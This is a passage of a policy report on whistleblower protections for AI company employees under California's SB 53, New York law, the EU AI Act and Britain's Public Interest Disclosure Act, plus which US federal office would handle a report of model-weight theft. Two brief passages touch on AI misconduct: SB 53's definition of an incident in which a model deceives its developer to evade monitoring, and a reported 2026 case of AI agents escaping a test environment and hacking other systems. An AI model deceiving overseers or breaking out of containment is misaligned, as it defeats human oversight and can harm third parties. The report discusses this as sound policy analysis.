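Nobody yet knows how many people count as covered employees. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the phrase probably includes most staff whose work relates to safety. It might include anyone responsible for information security, because the whistleblower chapter counts some thefts of model weights as critical safety incidents. A court could instead read the phrase to include only the few people who deal with catastrophic risks.

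### Who may receive the report

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not protect reports to anyone else, including journalists, even when a disaster is imminent.

The act does not define "federal authority". It is unclear whether a member of Congress would count, or which federal office would know how to handle a report. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. Other parts of the act indicate fairly clearly that it means California's, since they require the Attorney General to tell California's Legislature about the reports. The U.S. Attorney General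 would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

Covered employees can use a hotline that the Attorney General already ran for whistleblowers in all industries. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), state law requires the office to refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. During the initial review, officials must keep the names of the caller and the employer confidential. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the government channels for having no confidentiality requirement. This overstates the problem with the hotline, although the hotline law requires confidentiality only during the initial review.

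The Attorney General may then pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The office must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the company's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include the risk of exposing the person who made the report. But the act exempts these reports from California's public records law, so a company cannot get one by filing a records request.

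### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting dangers and violations anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. In practice, this requires a two-way messaging system that doesn't reveal the reporter's name, such as a web portal with a case number.

At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. The board should therefore hear of a complaint about an unsafe release within about three months, even if a manager does not act on it, but that may be too late if the model is due for release the following week.

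The act does not specify who should run the channel. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a company could give the job to its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or to an executive who might be the subject of a report. The act also does not expressly forbid the company from working out who sent a report, and limiting the channel to covered employees would make the sender easier to identify.

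An employee can use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger, but she can sue for retaliation under SB 53 only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. If she honestly reports a weak suspicion and her employer then identifies and fires her, she may have used the channel correctly and still have no claim.

### Notices, contracts and remedies

Every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights. It can post a notice in the workplace and send equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or it can send each covered employee a written notice once a year and have them acknowledge it. A company that chooses individual notices has to decide who is covered, and its mailing list would be useful evidence in a later dispute about whether an employee was protected.

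The act also bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. If it had been in force in May 2024, OpenAI could not have used an NDA to stop a current safety evaluator from writing to the Attorney General, though it could probably still have asked her not to criticise the company in public. The act's definition of covered employee does not mention former staff, so Kokotajlo, who had already resigned, might have had no claim.

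An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and the court applies the same contributing-factor test as in Trevor Murray's case against UBS. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her legal fees.

The employee can also ask for an injunction while the case is pending. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and it must consider whether refusing would deter other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. Murray waited more than five years for his jury verdict, and for an employee whose shares vest every few months, getting back to work quickly could be worth more than damages years later.

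The fine for retaliation is up to $10,000 per violation, while a large developer that breaks SB 53's transparency rules can owe up to $1 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue, so any real deterrent has to come from private lawsuits. Luskin points out that the act does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects expensive litigation over what a successful employee can recover. The act also leaves in place contracts that force disputes into private arbitration.

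### The company's own incident reports

SB 53 separately requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. An incident qualifies if it involves:

- theft of, tampering with or other unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
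- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The company has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must instead tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

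Most of these definitions require harm to have happened already. A company that discovers a foreign state has copied its model weights does not have to tell the Office of Emergency Services unless the theft leads to injury, death or catastrophic harm. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other systems. SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

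These gaps also affect whistleblowers. If a company has no duty to report an incident, an ordinary employee who reports it cannot cite the company's silence as a violation. A covered employee might have a stronger case by arguing that the hack showed a specific danger of a much worse escape later.

Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. The office must review companies' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. SB 53's whistleblower section does not protect an employee who reports this way, because it does not list the office as a recipient. She would have to rely on section 1102.5, which protects reports to any government agency, but only if they concern a violation of law.

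### Three people who report the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon once a user bypasses its safeguards. The company releases the model anyway, which its framework does not forbid, and publishes an honest summary of the results. Three people in California call the Attorney General's hotline, and the company fires all three.

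The first is the risk evaluator who ran the tests, and SB 53 protects her. She is almost certainly a covered employee because her job is to assess this kind of risk. The danger is one the law lists, and she can probably show reasonable cause to believe that it could kill more than 50 people.

The second is a software engineer who works on the billing system and read the results in a shared document. He knows as much about the danger as the evaluator does, but he has no responsibility for managing it, so SB 53's protection for reports of danger probably does not cover him. Section 1102.5 does not protect him either, because the company has broken no law. He might argue that his dismissal violated public policy, but the outcome would be hard to predict.

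He would be in a much stronger position if the company had promised in its framework to fix such a problem before release, or had left the result out of its published summary. He could then report a violation of SB 53, and section 1102.5 would protect him.

The third is a contractor who found the way around the safeguards. Neither statute covers contractors, so the company can generally end her contract whether or not it has broken the law. Her best hope is to persuade a court that she was really an employee. It helps her that California law presumes, for most Labor Code purposes, that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. If she works for an outside testing firm, section 1102.5 may protect her job there, but the developer could still stop hiring the firm.

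### How the bill became narrower

An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have protected all three. The Assembly committee analysed the bill in July 2025 and again in September, after amendments. Both analyses are titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

| | Draft of July 8, 2025 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who can report danger | Any employee | Those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
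| Contractors and outside risk assessors | Included | Left out |
| Danger that they can report | A catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any that the model conducts or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |

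The lower death threshold made the law slightly broader, but nearly every other change narrowed it. Legislators also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its September analysis that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns, and acknowledged that outside red-teamers and auditors had lost protection. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry.

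The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry. They argued that a "specific and substantial danger" is too subjective in research, where experts disagree about what counts as a risk, and that existing law was clearer for employees because it protected reports of illegal acts. Their point about clarity is reasonable, but they were wrong to claim that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health, because that act concerns fraud and securities rules.

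Wiener had a strong reason to compromise, because Newsom had vetoed his more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then appointed a working group to recommend an alternative. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener presented the new bill as based on the group's recommendations. Anthropic supported it and listed "clear whistleblower protections" among the bill's requirements for large developers.

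The narrower definition should also lead to better-informed reports, because the employees who manage these risks are probably the best at judging them. But this seems a weak reason to exclude contractors, whom frontier developers often hire to do safety testing.

Winshell (2025) made the harshest version of the criticism in the title of a December article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Luskin similarly argues that the law's many conditions may discourage people with reasonable concerns, and that some would do better with an ordinary claim for wrongful dismissal. She also objects to the exclusion for lawful federal activity, noting that the nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.

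These criticisms are strong for reports of dangers that break no law. But calling the law as a whole an "illusion" goes too far, because the duties SB 53 put on companies, combined with section 1102.5, protect many reports that no law protected in 2025.

### What the Attorney General can do with a report

If a report shows that a large frontier developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty does not apply to frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

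A report of a danger that breaks no law is much harder for the Attorney General to act on. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to inspect a model, order a test or delay a release. The hotline law requires the office to refer calls to the appropriate authority, but no California agency has authority over the safety of frontier models as such. The office can warn the governor or the federal government, which might be valuable in an emergency, but they would then decide what to do.

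The Legislature relied on this general hotline rather than the dedicated hotline for reports about AI that Bullock and Arnold had urged. They had warned the governor's working group that without set procedures, the chain of command might be unclear and officials might ignore critical information.

There is little public evidence about how well this works. The first official count of whistleblower reports will come from the Attorney General's annual reports to the Legislature and governor, which begin on January 1, 2027. The annual reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Because the law covers so few companies, even a short description of a case could identify the employer, so the annual reports may contain little more than totals.

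Slightly more is known about the Office of Emergency Services. When the law was new, the office had published contact details for companies' reports but had not yet released its official reporting system, according to Gray and Noveroske of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen others (2026), still treated how to sort and prioritise information about AI incidents as one of California's early design choices. It recommends that the state strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which therefore has at least one specialist in frontier AI policy. This does not show that the Attorney General's office, which receives the whistleblower reports, has similar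 expertise.

In preliminary results from a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, extremely few AI company insiders trusted the government to act on reports quickly and knowledgeably, despite California's existing protections. One American employee felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. SB 53's notices should help with this, at least for covered employees. Distrust of the government will probably persist until the Attorney General visibly acts on a report.

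### New York

New York's general whistleblower statute, Labor Law section 740, is broader than either California law. It protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of qualifying weapons or crimes. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger of significant harm to one person can be enough.

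Section 740 would probably protect the evaluator, the engineer and the contractor if they all worked in New York, even though the company had broken no law. They could report to a supervisor or to a public body, a term that includes law enforcement, regulators and legislators.

Before going to a public body, a New York worker must generally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a chance to fix the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, for example if she reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public health, or that her supervisor already knows and will not act. California has no such requirement. Section 740 also lists remedies that SB 53 leaves vague, including reinstatement, lost pay and, for wilful or malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

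New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier draft, which the California committee's September analysis described, had a whistleblower section for employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 per violation. The final law omits that section, so AI workers in New York rely on section 740. The RAISE Act still helps them by creating new duties whose violation they can report. For example, a developer must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, so an employee who knows that her company has not reported one can report a violation much sooner.

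## The EU AI Office's reporting tool and Britain's list of prescribed bodies

The European Union has a reporting channel specifically for AI, whereas California sends AI reports to a hotline that serves every industry. The EU's reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and enforces the rules for them under the 2024 AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the act, but it gives little help to staff on American contracts. Britain has an older law that protects people who report danger as well as lawbreaking, but Britain has not designated a body to receive reports about frontier models.

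### The tool

The AI Office launched its tool in late November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page invites reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's fuller list of these people, which includes former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and board members.

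A whistleblower can write in any official EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. A secure inbox lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who she is. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). It should report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases, on what it has done.

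Three members of staff receive all reports made through the EU AI Office's channel, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). It calls the channel the world's first to specialise in AI. AIWI advised the office on the channel's policies, so it is not wholly independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the safeguards work in practice.

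The office also welcomes information about activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust, even if the whistleblower can't name a rule that the company broke. But she is protected from retaliation only if she reasonably believes that there was a breach.

Members of the public have a separate complaints form. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page says that complainants must identify themselves, so an employee who uses this form by mistake loses her anonymity.

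### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

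The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and run its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, and can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, while California's Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation.

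A tip is particularly useful to an office with these powers. If an evaluator reports that her company left its worst bioweapons test result out of the file it sent to the AI Office, the office can ask the company for that specific result instead of having to rely on her copy.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment made the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also clarified the office's powers to inspect the providers of these systems remotely and on site. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives August 2, 2026, as the start date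 for these powers.

The act's largest gap is in its coverage of work done before a model's release. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. A developer might use a powerful model internally for months, to write code or run experiments, without selling it to anyone. Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Koch of AIWI write in a guide that it is unclear whether someone who reports risks from purely internal use would be protected. The same question applies to the OpenAI agents that escaped a test environment in 2026, although the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

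The office also needs enough people to use its powers. The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but only in its preamble, which does not bind the Commission to any particular budget.

### The law behind the tool

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* page, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the act.

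Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026. The Omnibus postponed many of the AI Act's other rules, including most rules on "high-risk" systems, but everything it did not postpone applied from that date, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's list of the main changes does not mention whistleblowers. Before August, a worker had to argue that her report concerned something the Directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

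The Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who have left the company. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and companies that the whistleblower owns or works for. If the evaluator, the billing engineer and the contractor from the California example all worked in Paris, the Directive would protect all three alike. It would also protect the contractor against early cancellation of her contract.

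The Directive covers breaches of the law, so in principle a danger that breaks no law falls outside it. But its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the "object or the purpose" of EU rules, and it covers breaches that are very likely but have not happened yet. The AI Act also makes many dangers unlawful. A company that releases a model knowing that it helps people make biological weapons has probably failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Koivula and Koch give the similar example of an employee who reports that a model has inadequate cybersecurity. In the United States, such an employee might struggle to find any law that the company had broken.

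To be protected, the whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it falls within the Directive's scope. She can report inside the company, to a national authority, or to both. Governments must encourage staff to report internally first where that would work and the whistleblower believes there is no risk of retaliation, but they cannot make this a condition of protection. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days, and give feedback within three months.

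Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies, including the AI Office, on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. Before the tool existed, Koivula and Koch thought national authorities would probably offer the strongest protection. That may still be true in practice, because national courts will decide retaliation cases and are more familiar with their own countries' authorities.

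### The burden of proof

Trevor Murray had to prove that his complaint contributed to his dismissal from UBS. Under Article 21(5) of the Directive, a worker only has to prove that she made a report and suffered a detriment. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the employer must show that it had "duly justified grounds".

Suppose a company in Paris fires a safety tester two months after she writes to the AI Office, and says it was cutting costs. The company has to produce evidence of the cuts and explain why it chose her. She does not need evidence, such as an email, that links the firing to her report. The company could also try to show that it did not know about the report, which would be easier if she had sent it anonymously.

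The Directive deals with contracts more thoroughly than American law does. A whistleblower does not breach a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed she needed to disclose the information to reveal a violation. She can use the same defence if the company sues her over trade secrets, copyright or defamation. No contract can waive these rights, and the Directive specifically rules out agreements that force future disputes into arbitration, which SB 53 leaves in place. She can still face prosecution if she committed a separate crime to get the information, and governments must penalise people who knowingly make false reports.

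### Uneven national laws

Directives require governments to pass national laws, which workers normally rely on in court. Koivula and Koch report that all member states had passed such laws by July 2025, but that the Commission had found shortcomings in several, including in what they covered and how well they protected people. At that point, member states had not added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and Ireland, where several American AI companies have their European headquarters, had not named an official to receive reports about AI.

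If a country has still not updated its law, it is unclear whether Article 87 is enough on its own to protect an employee who reports. A court might decide that it is, because the AI Act is a regulation and applies directly without any national law. An employer would reply that Article 87 only refers to a directive, which cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. The employee probably has the better argument, because Article 87 would otherwise achieve very little, but she might have to go through several courts to win.

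### Going public

The Directive sometimes protects people who take their information to the press or publish it themselves. A worker has this protection in any of the following situations:

- She reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit, which is normally three months.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
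- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach because, for example, someone may destroy the evidence.

An employee who complained only to her manager cannot use the first of these, no matter how long the manager ignored her. The second could matter a great deal for AI, because a company cannot recall model weights once it has published them. If an evaluator learns on Wednesday that a developer plans to publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday, she could reasonably argue that the damage would be irreversible and that the AI Office would not act in time.

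SB 53 does not protect public disclosures. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, Ganz and Koch (2026) recognise that international best practice protects such disclosures in cases of grave danger. But they do not recommend this protection for American bills, because they consider it unprecedented in the United States. They are too pessimistic about the precedents, since the law for federal employees can protect disclosures to a newspaper, as in the case of Teresa Chambers. However, few private-sector workers have similar protection.

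### National security and classified information

Article 3 of the Directive leaves governments responsible for national security and does not affect their laws on classified information. It also excludes reports about defence and security procurement, unless the relevant EU laws cover them. Koivula and Koch's summary, that national security matters are excluded, is broader than the text, because a subject can be important to national security without falling under the exclusion.

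An engineer in Paris might report that a foreign intelligence service could easily copy her company's model weights. The theft would harm national security, but her report is about the company's failure to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, so the Directive should protect her. The company cannot remove that protection by marking its documents "confidential", because only governments can classify information.

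Employees have less protection if the evidence is classified, because the Directive's protection for breaking confidentiality is subject to the rules on classified information. If a government agency tested a model with secret information about nuclear weapons and shared the results with a few cleared employees, one who uploaded them to the AI Office's tool could face prosecution. She might be able to report that the company ignored a serious test result without saying what the test found, but even that could reveal something secret. The AI Act also does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so there may be no breach to report.

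### An employee in San Francisco

The AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An evaluator in San Francisco whose company sells its model in Europe can therefore use the tool to report a breach, and the AI Office can do as much with her report as with one from Paris.

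But sending the report does not give her European protection against dismissal. Koivula and Koch explain that the Directive protects workers only if EU law governs the working relationship. A colleague who moved to San Francisco on an Irish contract would be protected, and so would someone who works in Dublin on an American contract. The evaluator works in California on a California contract, so she would not be protected, whatever her citizenship.

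American law offers little protection for reports to the AI Office. SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient. Section 1102.5 protects reports about violations of federal, state or local law, so a breach of the AI Act alone does not qualify. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor Dodd-Frank protects reports to foreign regulators.

She would be in a stronger position if she also reported to someone American law recognises. If her company hid a test result from the AI Office, it may have hidden it from the public too. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53, and she could report the violation to California's Attorney General. AIWI notes that she might also qualify for protection through the SEC if the company misled its shareholders, but this requires a separate report. If the company then fired her, she would only have to show that one of the American reports contributed to its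 decision, even if the European one contributed too.

The 2016 US trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to lawyers and to federal, state and local officials, but not to foreign officials in Brussels. A company might sue an employee for sending the AI Office a file that she could safely have given to the Attorney General. Federal law also punishes the theft of trade secrets more severely when the thief knows that it will benefit a foreign government. A prosecutor would probably find it hard to treat a safety report as espionage, but the possibility of prosecution could frighten people. AIWI advises insiders to speak to a lawyer before they use the tool.

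In practice, the evaluator's main protection is her anonymity, which she may lose if the AI Office asks her company for a test result that few people have seen.

### Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added a chapter on whistleblowers to Britain's main employment statute. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, damage to the environment, and danger to "the health or safety of any individual". The breach can happen abroad and can involve another country's law.

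A British worker can therefore report a dangerous model even if the company has broken no law. The act covers workers outside safety roles, does not require the danger to threaten 50 people, and has no list of qualifying weapons. It also voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure.

The danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely" to happen, which could be a problem for warnings about AI. In *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster would fail that test if she had to show that the disaster was likely. But she could argue, on what seems the more natural reading, that she only has to show that people are likely to be endangered, and that a 5% chance of a disaster already endangers them.

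The act's causation test protects employees less than those in American or EU law. An employee wins an unfair dismissal claim only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason she lost her job. For lesser punishments, such as demotion, the disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer. Compensation has no upper limit. Within seven days of dismissal, an employee can ask the tribunal to keep her contract going until the hearing.

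### Who is on the list

The act makes it easiest to report to an employer. A worker who reports outside the company has the clearest protection if she reports to a "prescribed person", a body or official on a list that ministers maintain. She must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body or official's area and that her information is substantially true.

As of 2025, the list had no body for the safety of frontier models, and it did not include the AI Security Institute, the government organisation that tests them. Some listed bodies cover part of the subject. The Information Commissioner takes reports about the misuse of personal data. The Health and Safety Executive takes reports about risks to the public from work activities. These could arguably include training a dangerous model, but the agency mostly deals with places such as factories and building sites. Members of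 Parliament are also on the list, but only for matters that the list also assigns to another person or body.

An evaluator at Google DeepMind in London might find that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon, and her managers might decide to release it anyway. Her report to those managers is protected. The AI Security Institute probably understands the result better than anyone else in government, but it is not on the list, so she has to meet stricter conditions if she then writes to it. She must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. She must also meet a further condition, such as having already told her employer or the problem being "exceptionally serious".

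She would have a good chance of meeting these conditions. A tribunal must consider whom she told, and a confidential message to a government institute is much easier to defend than a post on social media. But she would not know the outcome until after she had taken the risk. Google DeepMind could remove this doubt by allowing staff to contact the institute under its whistleblowing policy. The act treats a disclosure made under a procedure the employer has authorised as a disclosure to the employer, so staff would have the same protection as when they speak to a manager.

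The institute could do less with her report than the AI Office could. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and cannot compel a company to hand over documents or delay a release. It could warn ministers or raise the problem with Google.

She could also use the AI Office's tool, because Google sells its models in the EU. Britain has left the EU, so the Directive would not protect her unless EU law governed her contract. The AI Office is not on Britain's list either, so to be protected under British law she would have to meet the same conditions as for a report to the institute. The advantage of reporting to the AI Office is that it can demand the test results from Google.

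### Proposals for reform

Most of Britain's recent proposals concern whistleblowers in general. The government began a review of the whistleblowing framework in 2023 and published the resulting research in July 2025. The Employment Rights Act 2025 made sexual harassment an explicit ground for a protected disclosure from April 2026, but added nothing about AI.

A more ambitious 2022 bill from Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, would have replaced the 1998 act and created an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards, handle reports and order compensation. The bill did not pass, and the 2025 act did not create such an office. The charity Protect, which advises on about 3,000 cases a year according to AIWI's *Contact Hub*, has campaigned for a law requiring employers to investigate concerns that staff raise. The 1998 act does not require this, so a company can ignore a warning as long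 as it does not punish the person who gave it.

Adding the AI Security Institute to the list would be a smaller change and would help AI staff sooner. Ministers can add a body by order, without a new act of Parliament, as they did in June 2025 for government departments that enforce sanctions. The institute's staff would then need a secure way to receive reports, and Parliament would have to pass a separate law to let the institute compel a company to respond.

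## Which US federal office would take a report of model theft

The United States has no equivalent of Britain's list of prescribed bodies. An AI company employee who wants to warn the federal government has to work out which office handles her kind of problem, and at least half a dozen could claim jurisdiction over it.

Suppose a security engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco finds logs suggesting that someone copied a model's weights to a server abroad. Security researchers have linked the server to a foreign intelligence service. Her managers call the evidence ambiguous and decide not to tell the government. The company is private. Assume for now that it has no federal contracts and that none of the information is classified.

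The managers may not have broken any law. A company generally has no duty to report a crime against itself, and SB 53 does not require it to report a theft that has not yet caused harm. (If the company were publicly traded, it would have to tell investors about a material breach, and the engineer could report it to the SEC if it didn't.) But whoever took the weights probably committed a serious federal crime, so she has a crime to report even if her employer did nothing illegal.

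### What staff said about theft in 2024

*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report on the national security risks of advanced AI that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI. The company interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Many technical staff privately thought that their labs' security could not withstand a sustained campaign by a sophisticated thief. The report judged that attempts to steal models would probably succeed unless the US government directly helped the labs, and that some might have succeeded already.

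Gladstone withheld the names of the employees and their companies, so outsiders could not check the claims or tell how many labs they described. Gladstone also wanted forceful government action and may have picked the excerpts that best supported it. The findings are good evidence of what some insiders believed in early 2024 but weak evidence about security today.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said his firm had become a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers at the leading labs. Many of these researchers expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. Gladstone could put their warnings in a report, but it had no power to investigate a theft.

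### The FBI

The FBI is the obvious office to take the engineer's report. It investigates computer break-ins and violations of the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Under that law, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. Agents can interview staff and, with a judge's approval, search the company's servers even if the managers object.

Prosecutors have used these laws to protect AI technology. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A jury convicted him in January 2026.

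Anyone can send the FBI a tip through its website without giving a name. The FBI has also published a form for this crime, the *Checklist for Reporting an Economic Espionage or Theft of Trade Secrets Offense*, for people who believe that they or their company have been victims. The wording arguably covers the engineer, but a company's lawyers would normally fill in such a form, and her company's lawyers work for managers who have decided not to report.

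The FBI has no duty to open a case or to tell the employee what it has done. It can keep a confidential source's name out of public records, but she might have to testify if the case went to trial. Investigators would probably also ask the company for its logs, which could identify her if few people had examined them. The company may resist the investigation because a trial could publicise weaknesses in its security. To convict someone of stealing a trade secret, prosecutors must show that the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

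Retaliating against someone for truthfully reporting a federal offence is a federal crime punishable by up to 10 years in prison, but only a prosecutor can bring the case, and courts have generally not let workers sue under the statute. The engineer would have a better claim under California's section 1102.5. A state appeals court ruled in 2013 that this section can cover lawbreaking by people other than the employer. The 2016 trade-secret immunity should also protect her if she gives the FBI the logs in confidence, since she is reporting a suspected crime.

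It is less clear how much attention her tip would get. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Discusses FBI Warning of AI-Enabled Trade Secret Threats* (2026) describes growing collaboration between law enforcement and companies against economic espionage, following a warning from the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division. But the think tank ITIF argues that changes in priorities at the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security have weakened the government's ability to detect Chinese theft.

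Much of the government's recent concern has been about "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, though theft of the weights is worse. A US advisory quoted by CyberScoop calls for the government, private industry and allied nations to share information about distillation. That depends on companies being willing to talk, and the engineer's company is not.

### The cybersecurity agency

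The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps organisations remove intruders from their networks and warns others about the intruders' methods. Under a 2016 presidential directive, the FBI pursues the attacker after a major cyber incident while Homeland Security helps the victim.

Individuals can report to CISA through its general incident form or by telephone. But CISA usually cannot enter a private company's network without the company's consent, so if the managers denied that anything had happened, it could do little except pass the tip to the FBI. CISA has no general duty to respond to an employee's report, and no federal law specifically protects AI company employees who report to it.

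A 2022 law required CISA to write rules under which companies in critical infrastructure must report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. If those rules cover her employer, the managers' failure to report the theft would itself be a violation that she could report. The rules might not cover a frontier developer, since lawmakers mainly had power grids, hospitals and similar services in mind.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test AI agents. The ninth of its ten practices is "Notify Government". However, the guidance is for organisations, not for individuals who disagree with their organisation, and it concentrates on incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. A foreign state's theft of model weights would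 not meet that definition.

### The export control bureau

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which technologies need a licence to leave the country, and investigates people who export them without one. It has its own criminal investigators and takes tips through a form and a hotline. Export control law limits what the bureau can publish about its investigations, which gives a source some confidentiality. The bureau does not have to tell her what it did with her tip.

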